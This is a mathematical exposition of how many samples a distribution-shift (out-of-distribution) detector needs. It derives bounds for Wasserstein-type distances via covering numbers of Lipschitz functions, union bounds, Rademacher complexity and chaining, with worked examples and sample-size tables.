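# How many samples an out-of-distribution detector needs: guarantees from Lipschitz test functions and covering numbers

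## Detecting a distribution shift by comparing samples

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when the data reaching a statistical or machine-learning system no longer come from the distribution it was built and tested on. A model's measured accuracy holds for data like its test data. If a hospital installs a new scanner, or dirt builds up on a road camera, accuracy can fall without any error message. Data from the original distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are OOD.

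A distribution-based detector compares a reference sample of n points known to be ID with a test batch of m points from deployment. It estimates a distance between the distribution P behind the reference sample and the distribution Q behind the batch, and raises an alarm when the estimate is large. Two finite samples differ even when P and Q are the same, so an alarm is informative only if the samples are large enough to bring the estimate close to the true distance.

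### One input or a whole batch

Much of the work on OOD detection is about judging single inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) formulates this task as a hypothesis test on one point x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from P, and the detector rejects it when a score φ(x) falls below a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, which is 50% for guessing. *CCD* (2026) is a detector for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that classify the rows of a new table from labelled example rows. Its mean AUROC over 14 tables was 81.8%, the best of 17 detectors. That figure measures how well a score ranks individual rows, but not how many rows a comparison of distributions would need.

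Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that detecting a shift in a batch is a different problem from detecting a single anomalous input. With one test example, shift detection reduces to anomaly detection, and a test on a batch cannot determine whether any given member is ID. One of their simulated shifts removes a fraction of the images in class 0, which are the zeros in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Every remaining image is an ordinary digit, so a detector of single inputs has no basis for flagging any of them, but the class proportions have changed and a large enough batch will show it. A batch test can also miss one very unusual input among 1,000, because that input has only a thousandth of the weight in any average. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors on batches of 10 to 10,000 images.

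### A known reference and a sampled one

Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) review 118 methods in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* and distinguish between treating a dataset as a set of points in space and treating it as a sample from an underlying distribution. Distribution-based detectors take the second view. In the two-sample setting, the detector has only samples from P and Q and must decide whether P = Q. In the one-sample setting, it has P itself, for instance because an engineer wrote the simulator that generates the reference data. Computer scientists call these problems closeness testing and identity testing, respectively (*Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, 2015).

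A test needs fewer samples when the reference distribution P is known. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2015) treats a known reference as the limit of an ever larger reference sample, and shows how the required batch size falls as that sample grows, for distributions over k possible values. For k = 1,000,000 and a fixed size of shift, ignoring constant factors, a test with two unknown distributions and equal samples needs about k^(2/3) = 10,000 draws from each. If the reference sample grows to a million, the batch can shrink to about √k = 1,000. A fully known reference requires the same batch size, so more reference data cannot reduce it further. Estimating the distance to a fixed accuracy is harder than testing in either case and takes on the order of k/log k draws, or about 70,000.

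Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, define a test as a function that maps the pooled data to 0 or 1, normally by checking whether a statistic exceeds a threshold. The level α is the false-alarm probability that the user allows. The power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift, and it depends on the shift and the sample sizes. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows the effect of the shift on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. It adds noise with mean μ to every pixel, repeats a two-sample test 100 times at each μ between 0 and 0.5, and finds that the share of alarms rises with μ.

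Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a fixed level of reliability. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines it as the number necessary and sufficient to distinguish P = Q from the case where P and Q are at least ε apart, with probability at least 1 − δ. Many published guarantees for detectors give only a sufficient number. Both kinds of result require a minimum distance ε because no finite sample can reveal an arbitrarily small shift.

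### Distances built from test functions

A test function f assigns a real number to every input. If its average under P differs from its average under Q, then P and Q differ. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest such difference over a chosen class F of test functions:

γ_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|.

The distance depends on the choice of F. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, observe that with no restriction on F the distance is infinite whenever P ≠ Q. The usual restriction limits how steep the functions in F can be. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that its values at any two points x and y differ by at most L times the distance ρ(x, y) between them.

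Taking all functions with L at most 1 gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1. (A class with a larger L multiplies every difference by L, so its IPM is L · W1.) There is another description of the same quantity. Picture P as a heap of earth and Q as the heap wanted in its place: W1 is the least average distance over which the earth must travel. Half of the equivalence is easy to see. For any plan that moves mass from X to Y, and any 1-Lipschitz f,

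E_P f − E_Q f = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E ρ(X, Y),

so each test function puts a floor under the cost of every plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem supplies the other half: the highest floor equals the lowest cost, on any separable space where the average distances are finite.

Two metrics related to W1 restrict the test function f differently. The bounded-Lipschitz metric, also called the Dudley metric, requires the largest absolute value of f plus its Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. Total variation only requires f to stay between −1 and 1, so f can jump abruptly. Under this definition, total variation ranges from 0 to 2, though many authors halve it.

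In practice P and Q are unknown, so the detector computes the plug-in estimate γ_F(Pₙ, Qₘ), where Pₙ puts weight 1/n on each reference point and Qₘ puts weight 1/m on each batch point. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for W1 this estimate is the optimal value of a linear program. The program assigns a number to each of the n + m points so that no two numbers differ by more than the distance between their points, and maximises the difference between the reference average and the batch average.

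The plug-in estimate of total variation is useless on continuous data. Let f be 1 on the sample points and −1 everywhere else. Its sample average is 1 and its true average is −1, so the estimated distance between the sample and its own distribution is 2, the maximum, however large the sample is. A Lipschitz function cannot change this abruptly, because if it is high at a sample point, it must stay fairly high nearby.

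### Twenty points on a line

Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q be uniform on [0.1, 1.1], as if a sensor had drifted upward by 0.1. The test function f(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1 and has mean 0.5 under P and 0.6 under Q, so W1 is at least 0.1. Moving every point right by 0.1 is a transport plan with average distance 0.1, so W1 is at most 0.1. Hence W1 = 0.1, and f(x) = x attains it. For the same shift, the Dudley metric is about 0.065 and the total variation is 0.2.

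Now suppose that nothing has drifted, and that the reference sample and the batch each hold n = 20 points from P. The true distance is 0. On a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which for equal samples is the average gap after sorting both and pairing smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on. At position x the fraction of sample points below x has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/n. The difference between the two fractions therefore has mean 0 and variance 2x(1 − x)/n. A normal variable has an average absolute size of √(2/π) standard deviations, and the integral of √(x(1 − x)) over [0, 1] is π/8, so

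E W1(Pₙ, Qₙ) ≈ √(2/π) · √(2/n) · π/8 = (√π/4)/√n ≈ 0.443/√n.

At n = 20 this is 0.099, so two samples from the same distribution appear, on average, as far apart as the drift would actually move the distribution.

The normal approximation is good even at this size. Merging the 40 points in order and stepping up for each reference point and down for each batch point gives a random walk that ends where it began. All C(2n, n) orderings are equally likely, and averaging the area under the walk's absolute value over them gives an exact mean of 4ⁿ/(2(2n + 1) · C(2n, n)), which is 0.097 for n = 20. The large-n constant agrees with *Expected maximum of bridge random walks & Lévy flights* (2021), which gives a mean absolute area of √π/(2√8) ≈ 0.313 for such walks in units suited to one sample; for two samples of equal size the mean is √2 times as large. The square-root rate fits the results of Caracciolo,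 D'Achille and Sicuro (2017), who match two sets of uniform points in *Random Euclidean matching problems in one dimension* and find that the mean p-th power of the distance between matched points falls as n^(−p/2) for p > 1.

With the drift present, a similar calculation gives an average estimate near 0.13. The estimate for unshifted samples has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so estimates with and without the drift overlap heavily. Reducing the average noise to a tenth of the drift takes about 2,000 points in each sample. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used 20,000 points per case in a one-dimensional benchmark of four two-sample tests. Uniform samples of that size would lie 0.003 apart.

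Sampling noise is a bigger obstacle here than the search over many test functions. Suppose the right test function, f(x) = x, were known in advance, so the detector only had to compare the two sample means. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(1/(6n)), which at n = 20 is 0.091, nearly as large as the drift of 0.1. At level 0.05, this test has a power of about 20%. To reach 80%, it needs 131 points in each sample, or a batch of 66 if the mean and variance of P are known.

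In this example, a detector that knows P exactly can still usually detect the shift, because no ID point can exceed 1 and a tenth of the drifted points do. An alarm on any point above 1 never goes off falsely, and it misses a drifted batch of 20 with probability only 0.9²⁰, about 12%. The noise of 0.1 therefore limits how well W1 can be estimated from these samples, but it doesn't prove that the shift is undetectable. This difference between estimating and detecting will matter when an estimated distance is used to trigger an alarm with a calibrated threshold.

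### What a guarantee has to bound

IPMs obey the triangle inequality, so a route from P to Q by way of the two samples is never shorter than the direct one:

γ(P, Q) ≤ γ(P, Pₙ) + γ(Pₙ, Qₘ) + γ(Qₘ, Q).

The same holds with the distributions and the samples exchanged. Together the two inequalities give

|γ(Pₙ, Qₘ) − γ(P, Q)| ≤ γ(Pₙ, P) + γ(Qₘ, Q).

The left side is the error of the detector's estimate. The right side adds the distance between P and the reference sample to the distance between the batch and the distribution it came from. A bound on the distance between a distribution and a sample of n points therefore gives a bound on the detector's error. If P is known, the first term is zero. If the batch has only 20 points, more reference data doesn't reduce the second term. In the example, each term averages 0.313/√20 = 0.070, which gives a bound of 0.14, larger than the actual average error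 of 0.10.

The W1 distance between a distribution and its own sample is the largest error, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, from using a function's sample average to estimate its true average. On a space of diameter D, the values of any such function span at most D, so if the function is fixed in advance, its sample average has a standard deviation of at most D/(2√n) in any dimension. But the function with the largest error depends on the sample. For example, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample point. This function is 1-Lipschitz and averages exactly 0 on the sample, while its true average is the expected distance from a new point to the nearest sample point. That distance is small for 20 points on a line, but it need not be small in many dimensions, where even large samples leave most of the volume far from any point.

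A guarantee therefore has to hold for all the test functions at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class must have a sample average within η of its true average. Because the class is infinite, we can add up the failure probabilities only after using covering numbers to replace the class with a finite list of functions.

The bounds in the following sections also assume that the n reference points are independent draws from P, the m batch points are independent draws from Q, and the two samples are independent of each other. Stolte and colleagues assume independence for most of the methods they review. The triangle inequality holds without it, but every bound on γ(Pₙ, P) below requires it. Features learned from the data can violate independence unnoticed, so Rabanser and colleagues fit their dimension reduction on training data and run the comparison on separate validation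 and test sets. Deployment data violate it more often, because consecutive video frames or repeated visits by one patient are near-copies of each other. In the uniform example, a batch of 100 points made of 20 distinct readings, each recorded five times, has an average distance of 0.070 from the true distribution, compared with 0.031 for 100 independent readings.

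## How many Lipschitz functions there are: covering numbers

Infinitely many functions are 1-Lipschitz, but functions that are close everywhere have nearly the same averages. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every x, then the true averages of f and g differ by at most ε, and so do their sample averages. The sampling error E_P f − E_{Pₙ} f is therefore within 2ε of the sampling error of g. Now take a finite list g₁, …, g_N such that every f in the class F is within ε of some member. Then

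sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_{Pₙ} f| ≤ 2ε + max over i of |E_P gᵢ − E_{Pₙ} gᵢ|,

and the right side involves only N functions. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, takes the same step for linear predictors. The members of the list need not be Lipschitz themselves, since only their averages matter.

The covering number N(ε, F) is the length of the shortest such list, and the metric entropy is its logarithm. For a domain M, N(r, M) is the smallest number of balls of radius r, centred in M, that cover M. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) introduced the entropy in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. They counted sets of diameter 2ε and took logarithms to base 2, so their entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to accuracy ε, as *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* explains. Logarithms here are natural unless the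 text gives a figure in bits. The logarithm is useful because the chance of a large error for one fixed function falls exponentially with the sample size, so the number of samples needed for a list of N functions grows only about as fast as log N.

The class of 1-Lipschitz functions has to be restricted before a finite list can cover it, because it contains every constant function and no finite list comes close to all the constants. Adding a constant to f changes its average under P and under Q by the same amount, so requiring f(x₀) = 0 at some chosen point x₀ does not change W1. On a domain of diameter D, the values of the remaining functions lie between −D and D.

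### An exact count on the line

Every 1-Lipschitz function on [0, 1] with f(0) = 0 is within ε = 0.05, at every point, of some function on a finite list. To build the list, we divide the interval into 20 pieces of length 0.05. The list contains every zigzag that is 0 on the first piece and then rises or falls with slope 1 on each of the other 19, so it has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 functions.

We build a zigzag g near a given f from left to right. On the first piece, f stays between −0.05 and 0.05. If g is within 0.05 of f at some grid point, then by the next grid point f has moved by at most 0.05, so it is within 0.10 of g's current height. We make g rise by 0.05 if f is then above that height and fall by 0.05 otherwise, so the new gap is at most 0.05. Between the two grid points, f is never steeper than g, so f − g moves in only one direction and stays between its values at the ends.

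No shorter list works. If we instead cut [0, 1] into 19 equal pieces, each slightly longer than 0.05, we can draw 2¹⁹ zigzags that start at 0 and have slope 1 or −1 on every piece. Any two zigzags are 2/19 ≈ 0.105 apart at the end of the first piece where their slopes differ. Two functions within 0.05 of the same member of the list are at most 0.10 apart, so each zigzag must have its own member. The covering number is therefore exactly 524,288, and the entropy is 19 log 2 ≈ 13.2. For small ε the entropy is about (1/ε) log 2, or one binary choice for each stretch of length ε.

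### Cells in several dimensions

We measure distance on the unit cube [0, 1]^d by the maximum norm, the largest difference in any one coordinate. If we divide the cube into cells of side ε, every point is within ε/2 of the centre of its cell. We round f at each centre to the nearest multiple of ε and let g take that value on the whole cell. f changes by at most ε/2 between a point and its cell's centre, and rounding adds an error of at most ε/2, so g is within ε of f.

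The centres of two neighbouring cells are ε apart, so f changes by at most ε between them, and the rounded values are equal or one step apart. If we visit the cells in an order where each new cell borders an earlier one, each new cell has three possible values. If x₀ is the centre of the first cell, the list has at most 3^(s−1) members, where s = (1/ε)^d is the number of cells.

*Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User* (2025) uses this count with Euclidean distance. A cell of Euclidean diameter ε has side ε/√d, so at ε = 0.05 in three dimensions the construction needs 35³ = 42,875 cells, compared with 8,000 in the maximum norm. The class of Lipschitz functions is also larger under Euclidean distance, because Euclidean distances are never shorter than maximum-norm distances and so allow steeper functions. In two dimensions, *Exact Endpoint Asymptotics and Almost-Sure Limits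 for Uniform Empirical Measures* (2026) rounds values at the corners of a grid and follows a spanning tree, a set of links that reaches every corner without loops. Its proof allows five values at each step because it adds the largest possible rounding error at both ends of a link. The entropy is still at most a constant times ε⁻².

The reduction in entropy comes from knowing the value at a neighbouring cell. With values between −1 and 1 and steps of 0.05, a cell on its own has about 40 possible values and adds log 40 ≈ 3.7 to the entropy, whereas a cell with a known neighbour adds only log 3 ≈ 1.1. As ε shrinks, the first figure grows like log(1/ε) and the second stays fixed. A domain in separate pieces may offer no such reduction. In an extreme case, the domain consists of s points, each at distance 1 from all the others. Any assignment of values between 0 and 1 is then 1-Lipschitz, so the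 value at one point does not restrict the value at another. At ε = 0.05, each point requires 10 possible values, and the covering number is 10^s.

### The Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov bounds

Sriperumbudur and colleagues use two bounds from Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's work to prove that the plug-in estimate of W1 converges. The first holds on any totally bounded domain M, meaning one that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover:

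log N(ε, F) ≤ N(ε/4, M) · log(2⌈2D/ε⌉ + 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up to a whole number. Here every ball has its own free choice of value. The second bound is for convex domains:

log N(ε, F) ≤ N(ε/2, M) · log 2 + log(2⌈2D/ε⌉ + 1).

Only the function's starting height is now a free choice, and each ball multiplies the count by 2, as each piece of the line did.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, state that the second bound requires M to be connected and centred. M is centred if, for every subset of diameter 2r, some point of M lies within r of all the subset's members. The unit cube in the maximum norm is centred because the smallest box around such a subset has sides of at most 2r, so the box's midpoint is within r of every member.

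Sriperumbudur and colleagues infer that every convex domain is centred under any of the usual norms. This is false for Euclidean distance. The corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2r have diameter 2r, but the point closest to all three is 2r/√3 ≈ 1.15r from each. Von Luxburg and Bousquet make the same mistake when they call the Euclidean unit cube centred. The consequences are small, because the three-value argument works on any connected domain. If we cover M with balls of radius ε/2, any two of them are linked by a chain of overlapping balls, because M is connected. The centres of overlapping balls are at most ε apart, so each new ball again has three possible values. Replacing log 2 with log 3, which is 1.58 times as large, therefore makes the second bound valid for every connected domain.

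For the unit cube in the maximum norm, a ball of radius r is a cube of side 2r. At ε = 0.05, N(ε/2, M) is therefore 20^d, and the leading term of the second bound is 20^d · log 2. The first bound uses 40^d balls, each contributing log 81 ≈ 4.4. The last column below gives a lower bound on the entropy; the next subsection derives this bound.

| Dimension d | Bound for any totally bounded domain | Bound for a connected, centred domain | Lower bound |
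|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 18.3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 7,030 | 282 | 56 |
| 3 | 281,000 | 5,550 | 505 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 7.1 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10⁹ |

Other Lipschitz constants and diameters need no new argument. Dividing an L-Lipschitz function by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function and divides all errors by L, so covering the L-Lipschitz class at scale ε is the same task as covering the 1-Lipschitz class at scale ε/L. The relevant number of balls is then N(ε/(2L), M). Comparing volumes, Sutherland shows that covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions takes at least (R/r)^d and at most (3R/r)^d balls of radius r. A domain of diameter D fits inside a ball of radius D, so

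N(ε/(2L), M) ≤ (6LD/ε)^d,

and on a connected domain the entropy is at most of order (LD/ε)^d for fixed d. The product LD is the most that a test function can vary across the whole domain, so LD/ε is that range in units of the accuracy. Doubling L, doubling D and halving ε all have the same effect, and in ten dimensions each multiplies the leading term by 1,024. *Active Local Learning* (2020) reaches the same order on a cube with side l, using a grid of spacing ε/(3L) and values rounded to multiples of ε/3.

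### A packing of bumps

This upper bound might be large only because the construction is wasteful. To show that the class itself is large, it is enough to find many functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart, because no function in a covering list can be within ε of two of them.

We divide the unit cube into 9^d cells of side 1/9 and place in each a tent that is 1/18 high at the centre and falls with slope 1 to zero at the walls. Each tent can point up or down independently of the others. Every choice of signs produces a 1-Lipschitz function, because the tents meet at height zero. If two choices differ in even one cell, the two functions are 1/9 ≈ 0.111 apart at its centre, which for ε = 0.05 is more than 2ε = 0.10. There are 2^(9^d) choices, so the entropy at this ε is at least 9^d · log 2. For general L, ε and a cube of side D, the same argument gives a lower bound of about (LD/(2ε))^d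 · log 2, so no better construction of a cover can remove the exponent d.

At ε = 0.05 the leading terms of the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of (20/9)^d, which is nearly 3,000 in ten dimensions. Most of that gap comes from the upper bound, which uses cells of side ε. In high dimensions, using fewer, larger cells with more possible values each gives a smaller bound. With 11 cells along each edge, every point is within 1/22 of a centre. Rounding the value at each centre to the nearest multiple of 1/110 adds an error of at most 1/220, so the total error is at most 0.05. Neighbouring centres are 1/11 apart, so their values differ by at most ten rounding steps, and each cell has at most 21 possible values given its neighbour's. The entropy is then at most 11^d · log 21. In ten dimensions this is 7.9 × 10¹⁰, which is 90 times smaller than the Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov bound and only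 33 times the lower bound. In one or two dimensions the Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov bound is better.

In three dimensions, specifying a test function to accuracy 0.05 takes between 729 and about 5,850 bits. Specifying a point of the cube to the same accuracy takes about 10 bits, since 1,000 balls cover the cube. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves that, in general, the entropy of the 1-Lipschitz functions is exponentially larger than the entropy of their domain. Linear test functions have much smaller entropy. For functions w · x with |w| ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most 1, it is enough to cover the possible vectors w, and Sutherland's volume bound gives an entropy of at most d log(3/ε). In ten dimensions at ε = 0.05, the entropy is at most 41, compared with at least 2.4 billion for the Lipschitz class. The entropy of neural network classes with a fixed number of bounded parameters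 behaves similarly to the linear case.

The tents have a counterpart in any metric space. Choose as many points as possible with all distances greater than 2ε/L, and let α be the smallest distance among them. Assign each point the value Lα/2 or −Lα/2. No two values differ by more than Lα, so the assignment is L-Lipschitz on the chosen points, and McShane's extension theorem extends it to the whole space with the same constant. Two different assignments differ by Lα > 2ε somewhere. Sutherland shows that a largest separated set is also a cover, because any uncovered point would have been eligible to join it. The number of chosen points is therefore at least N(2ε/L, M). Von Luxburg and Bousquet state this lower bound for connected and centred spaces with L = 1, and a weaker one with N(4ε, M) for other spaces, but the argument just given requires neither condition. (Fixing f(x₀) = 0 uses up the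 choice at one point.)

Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) give the converse in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*. If, for every way of splitting a set of points in two, some L-Lipschitz function is above γ on one part and below −γ on the other, then the points must be at least 2γ/L apart. The set can therefore have no more points than fit in the domain at least that far apart, a number that shrinks as γ grows and rises with L.

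### Domains without coordinates

Some data have distances but no natural coordinates. Gottlieb and colleagues give the examples of text strings under edit distance and images under the earth-mover's distance. For such data, the doubling dimension can replace the exponent d because its definition uses only distances. It is log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number such that λ balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space. In d-dimensional space with the maximum norm, a ball is a cube that splits into 2^d cubes of half the side, so the doubling dimension is d. With Euclidean distance, it is proportional to d.

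Covering numbers follow by repeated halving. A space of diameter D lies in one ball of radius D, and after k halvings λ^k balls of radius D/2^k cover it. Reaching radius r takes log₂(D/r) halvings, rounded up, so with doubling dimension k₀,

N(r, M) ≤ (2D/r)^k₀.

For L-Lipschitz functions with values in [0, 1], we cover the space with balls of radius ε/(2L) and choose one of ⌈1/ε⌉ values on each ball. The error is again at most ε/2 + ε/2, and the entropy is at most (4LD/ε)^k₀ · log⌈1/ε⌉. The logarithmic factor remains because the space may be disconnected.

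Published versions of this bound have larger constants. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) quotes a bound of N(ε/(8L), M) · log(8/ε) from earlier work by Gottlieb and co-authors. Avital, Efremenko and colleagues (2020) improve it to N(ε/(4L), M) · log(3/ε) in *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss*. Their proof rounds f at one point per ball and extends the result to a 2L-Lipschitz function. Rounding can produce slopes steeper than 2L unless the points are at least ε/(2L) apart, which an arbitrary cover doesn't ensure. The bound is still correct, because using a constant value on each ball makes the extension unnecessary. The constants have a large effect. With L = D = 1, doubling dimension 3 and ε = 0.05, the bound of Avital and colleagues is 16.8 million and the one derived above is 1.5 million. For the three-dimensional cube, whose covering numbers are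 known exactly, the table gives 5,550.

The doubling dimension is useful because it can be much lower than the number of recorded coordinates. Avital and colleagues give the example of a low-dimensional curved surface inside a high-dimensional space. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) applies the idea to two-sample tests. In its analysis, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover a full ball grows as r^(−D), where D is the ambient dimension. For data on a surface, the surface's dimension replaces D.

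For a shift detector, this helps the two samples unequally. The triangle inequality gives an error bound with one term for the reference sample and one for the batch, and each term requires a cover of the support of its own distribution. Photographs from a clean camera may lie close to a low-dimensional surface, but if a fault adds independent noise to every pixel, the faulty images spread out in all pixel dimensions. The doubling dimension of the reference data then limits the error of the reference sample but not that of the batch.

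## From a finite cover to a required sample size

The largest error over a class of test functions is at most 2ε plus the largest error on a list that covers the class to accuracy ε. To get a sample size from this, we need the probability that a sample average is far from the true average. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality provides it. If f has values in [0, 1] and we choose it before seeing the data, then

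P(|E_P f − E_{Pₙ} f| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−2ns²).

For s = 0.2, the right side falls below 0.05 at n = 47.

### One list at one scale

Suppose we want W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ t with probability at least 1 − δ, on a domain of diameter 1. A 1-Lipschitz function f varies by at most 1 there, so we can add a constant to f to bring its values into [0, 1] without changing its error. We can also clip the functions on the list to [0, 1], because clipping never moves them farther from f.

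Let ε = t/4. The term 2ε then uses half of the allowed error t, and the functions on the list may each have an error of up to t/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one of them exceeds t/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2). The union bound adds these probabilities over the whole list, which gives 2N(t/4, F) exp(−nt²/2). The sum is at most δ when

n ≥ (2/t²) · (log N(t/4, F) + log(2/δ)).

On the unit cube with the maximum norm, the Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov bound for connected, centred domains gives log N(t/4, F) ≤ ⌈4/t⌉^d · log 2 + log(2⌈8/t⌉ + 1). For t = 0.2, the right-hand side is 20^d · log 2 + log 81, and 2/t² is 50. For δ = 0.05, log(2/δ) is 3.69. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for t = 0.2 and t = 0.1.

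| Dimension d | Points for t = 0.2 | Points for t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 7,300 |
| 2 | 14,300 | 224,000 |
| 3 | 278,000 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

In one dimension, the list has at most 2²⁰ · 81, or about 85 million, functions. With 1,098 points, each function has an error above 0.1 with probability at most 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the probability that any of them does is at most just under 0.05. In higher dimensions, the entropy accounts for almost the whole sample size, so the confidence level hardly matters. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds 50 · log 100 ≈ 230 points in every row of the t = 0.2 column.

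For a small error t, the required sample size is approximately n = 2 · 4^d · log 2 / t^(d+2). Solving for t gives an error of order n^(−1/(d+2)). In ten dimensions, halving the error therefore takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many points.

These sample sizes are sufficient, but some are far larger than necessary. In one dimension, the exact cover of 2¹⁹ zigzags reduces the requirement from 1,098 points to 843, but a different argument gives a much smaller number. On a line, W1 is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, so on [0, 1] it is at most the largest gap between them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the probability that this gap exceeds t by 2 exp(−2nt²), the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one function. So 47 points are enough for all 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] at once.

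In ten dimensions, much of the excess comes from the choice of list. For a general ε below t/2, the same argument requires

n ≥ log(2N(ε, F)/δ) / (2(t − 2ε)²).

The choice ε = t/4 minimises the leading term of this bound for d = 2, but a coarser list is better in higher dimensions. Suppose we divide each edge of the ten-dimensional cube into 6 parts and round the values at the cell centres to multiples of 1/120. Every function is then within ε = 0.0875 of the list, and each cell has at most 41 possible values given the value in a neighbouring cell. The entropy is about 6¹⁰ · log 41. Changing only the list in this way reduces the requirement at t = 0.2 from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.8 × 10¹¹.

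For classes with a fixed number of parameters, a single finite cover gives nearly as good an error bound as more elaborate arguments. Sutherland uses one for linear predictors with bounded weights and gets an error of order √(d log n / n), where a finer argument could remove the factor √(log n). For Lipschitz functions, using a single cover worsens the exponent of n in the bound.

### Random signs

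The union bound is wasteful here because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the functions on the list, even when the functions are nearly identical. If two functions differ by at most 0.1 everywhere, their averages over any sample also differ by at most 0.1. Chaining exploits this similarity by using lists at many scales. It is easiest to apply after replacing the unknown average E_P f with random signs.

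Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, makes the replacement by imagining a second sample of n independent points from P, called a ghost sample. The true average E_P f is the expected average of f over the ghost sample. Hence the expected largest gap between true and sample averages is at most the expected largest gap between the averages over the two samples. Exchanging the i-th real point and the i-th ghost point reverses the sign of the i-th term in this gap, but it doesn't change the joint distribution, because all the points are independent draws from P. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Separating the real points from the ghost points leaves two expressions with the same expectation, which is where the factor 2 in the next inequality comes from:

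E W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2 E Rₙ(F), where Rₙ(F) = E_σ sup over f in F of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|.

Rₙ(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample x₁, …, xₙ. It is large if, for most patterns of signs, the class contains a function that is high at the points with σᵢ = 1 and low at the others. (Sutherland's definition omits the absolute value. For the Lipschitz functions with f(x₀) = 0 this makes no difference, because the class contains −f whenever it contains f.)

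Suppose the sample points are all at least r apart. For any choice of signs, some 1-Lipschitz function equals r/2 at the points with a plus sign and −r/2 at the others, so the Rademacher complexity on this sample is at least r/2. A cube in d dimensions can hold n points about n^(−1/d) apart, so no argument based on Rademacher complexity can give a better rate than n^(−1/d) for all samples.

### A chain of lists

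To bound the complexity, we take lists with accuracies ε₀ = D, ε₁ = D/2, ε₂ = D/4 and so on down to ε_K. The list for ε₀ contains only the zero function, which is within D of every 1-Lipschitz function with f(x₀) = 0. For a given f, let g_k be the closest function on the k-th list. Then

f = (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_K − g_{K−1}) + (f − g_K).

Each bracket except the last is a correction from one list to the next finer one. Both g_k and g_{k−1} are close to f, so the correction is at most ε_k + ε_{k−1} = 3ε_k in absolute value. There are at most N(ε_k, F)² different corrections, one for each pair of functions. A standard result, Massart's lemma, states that among M functions with absolute value at most b, the expected largest average with random signs is at most b√(2 log M / n). The corrections at scale ε_k therefore contribute at most

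3ε_k · √(4 log N(ε_k, F) / n) = 6ε_k · √(log N(ε_k, F) / n).

The final bracket contributes at most ε_K. Adding up the scales and comparing the sum with an integral gives

Rₙ(F) ≤ ε_K + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(u, F)) du, with u running from ε_K/2 to D/2.

This is Dudley's entropy integral, cut off at a small scale. Von Luxburg and Bousquet prove a version equal to 2ε plus (4√2/√n) times the integral from ε/4 upwards. We get the coefficient 4√2 ≈ 5.7 instead of 12 if the lists contain only members of the class and we link each function on a fine list to one fixed parent on the next coarser list, because the links are then fewer and shorter.

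In the single-list argument, the large entropy of a fine list multiplies the full range of the functions. In the chain, the entropy at scale ε multiplies corrections of size about ε. With an entropy of order ε^(−d), scale ε contributes on the order of

ε · √(ε^(−d)/n) = ε^(1−d/2)/√n.

In one dimension, scale ε contributes √ε/√n, which shrinks at finer scales. The coarse scales therefore dominate, the integral is finite down to zero, and the total is of order n^(−1/2). In two dimensions, every scale contributes about 1/√n. The number of useful scales grows like log n, so the total is of order log n/√n.

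In three or more dimensions, the finest scale dominates and the integral diverges at zero, so the chain has to stop at a positive scale. It is sensible to stop where the contribution ε^(1−d/2)/√n equals the leftover error ε, which gives ε = n^(−1/d) and an expected error of that order. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) obtains the same three cases from an explicit cover of the Lipschitz functions on the cube with Euclidean distance, where the bounds also contain a factor √d. It describes the transport cost as dominated by global features in one dimension and by local irregularities in three or more.

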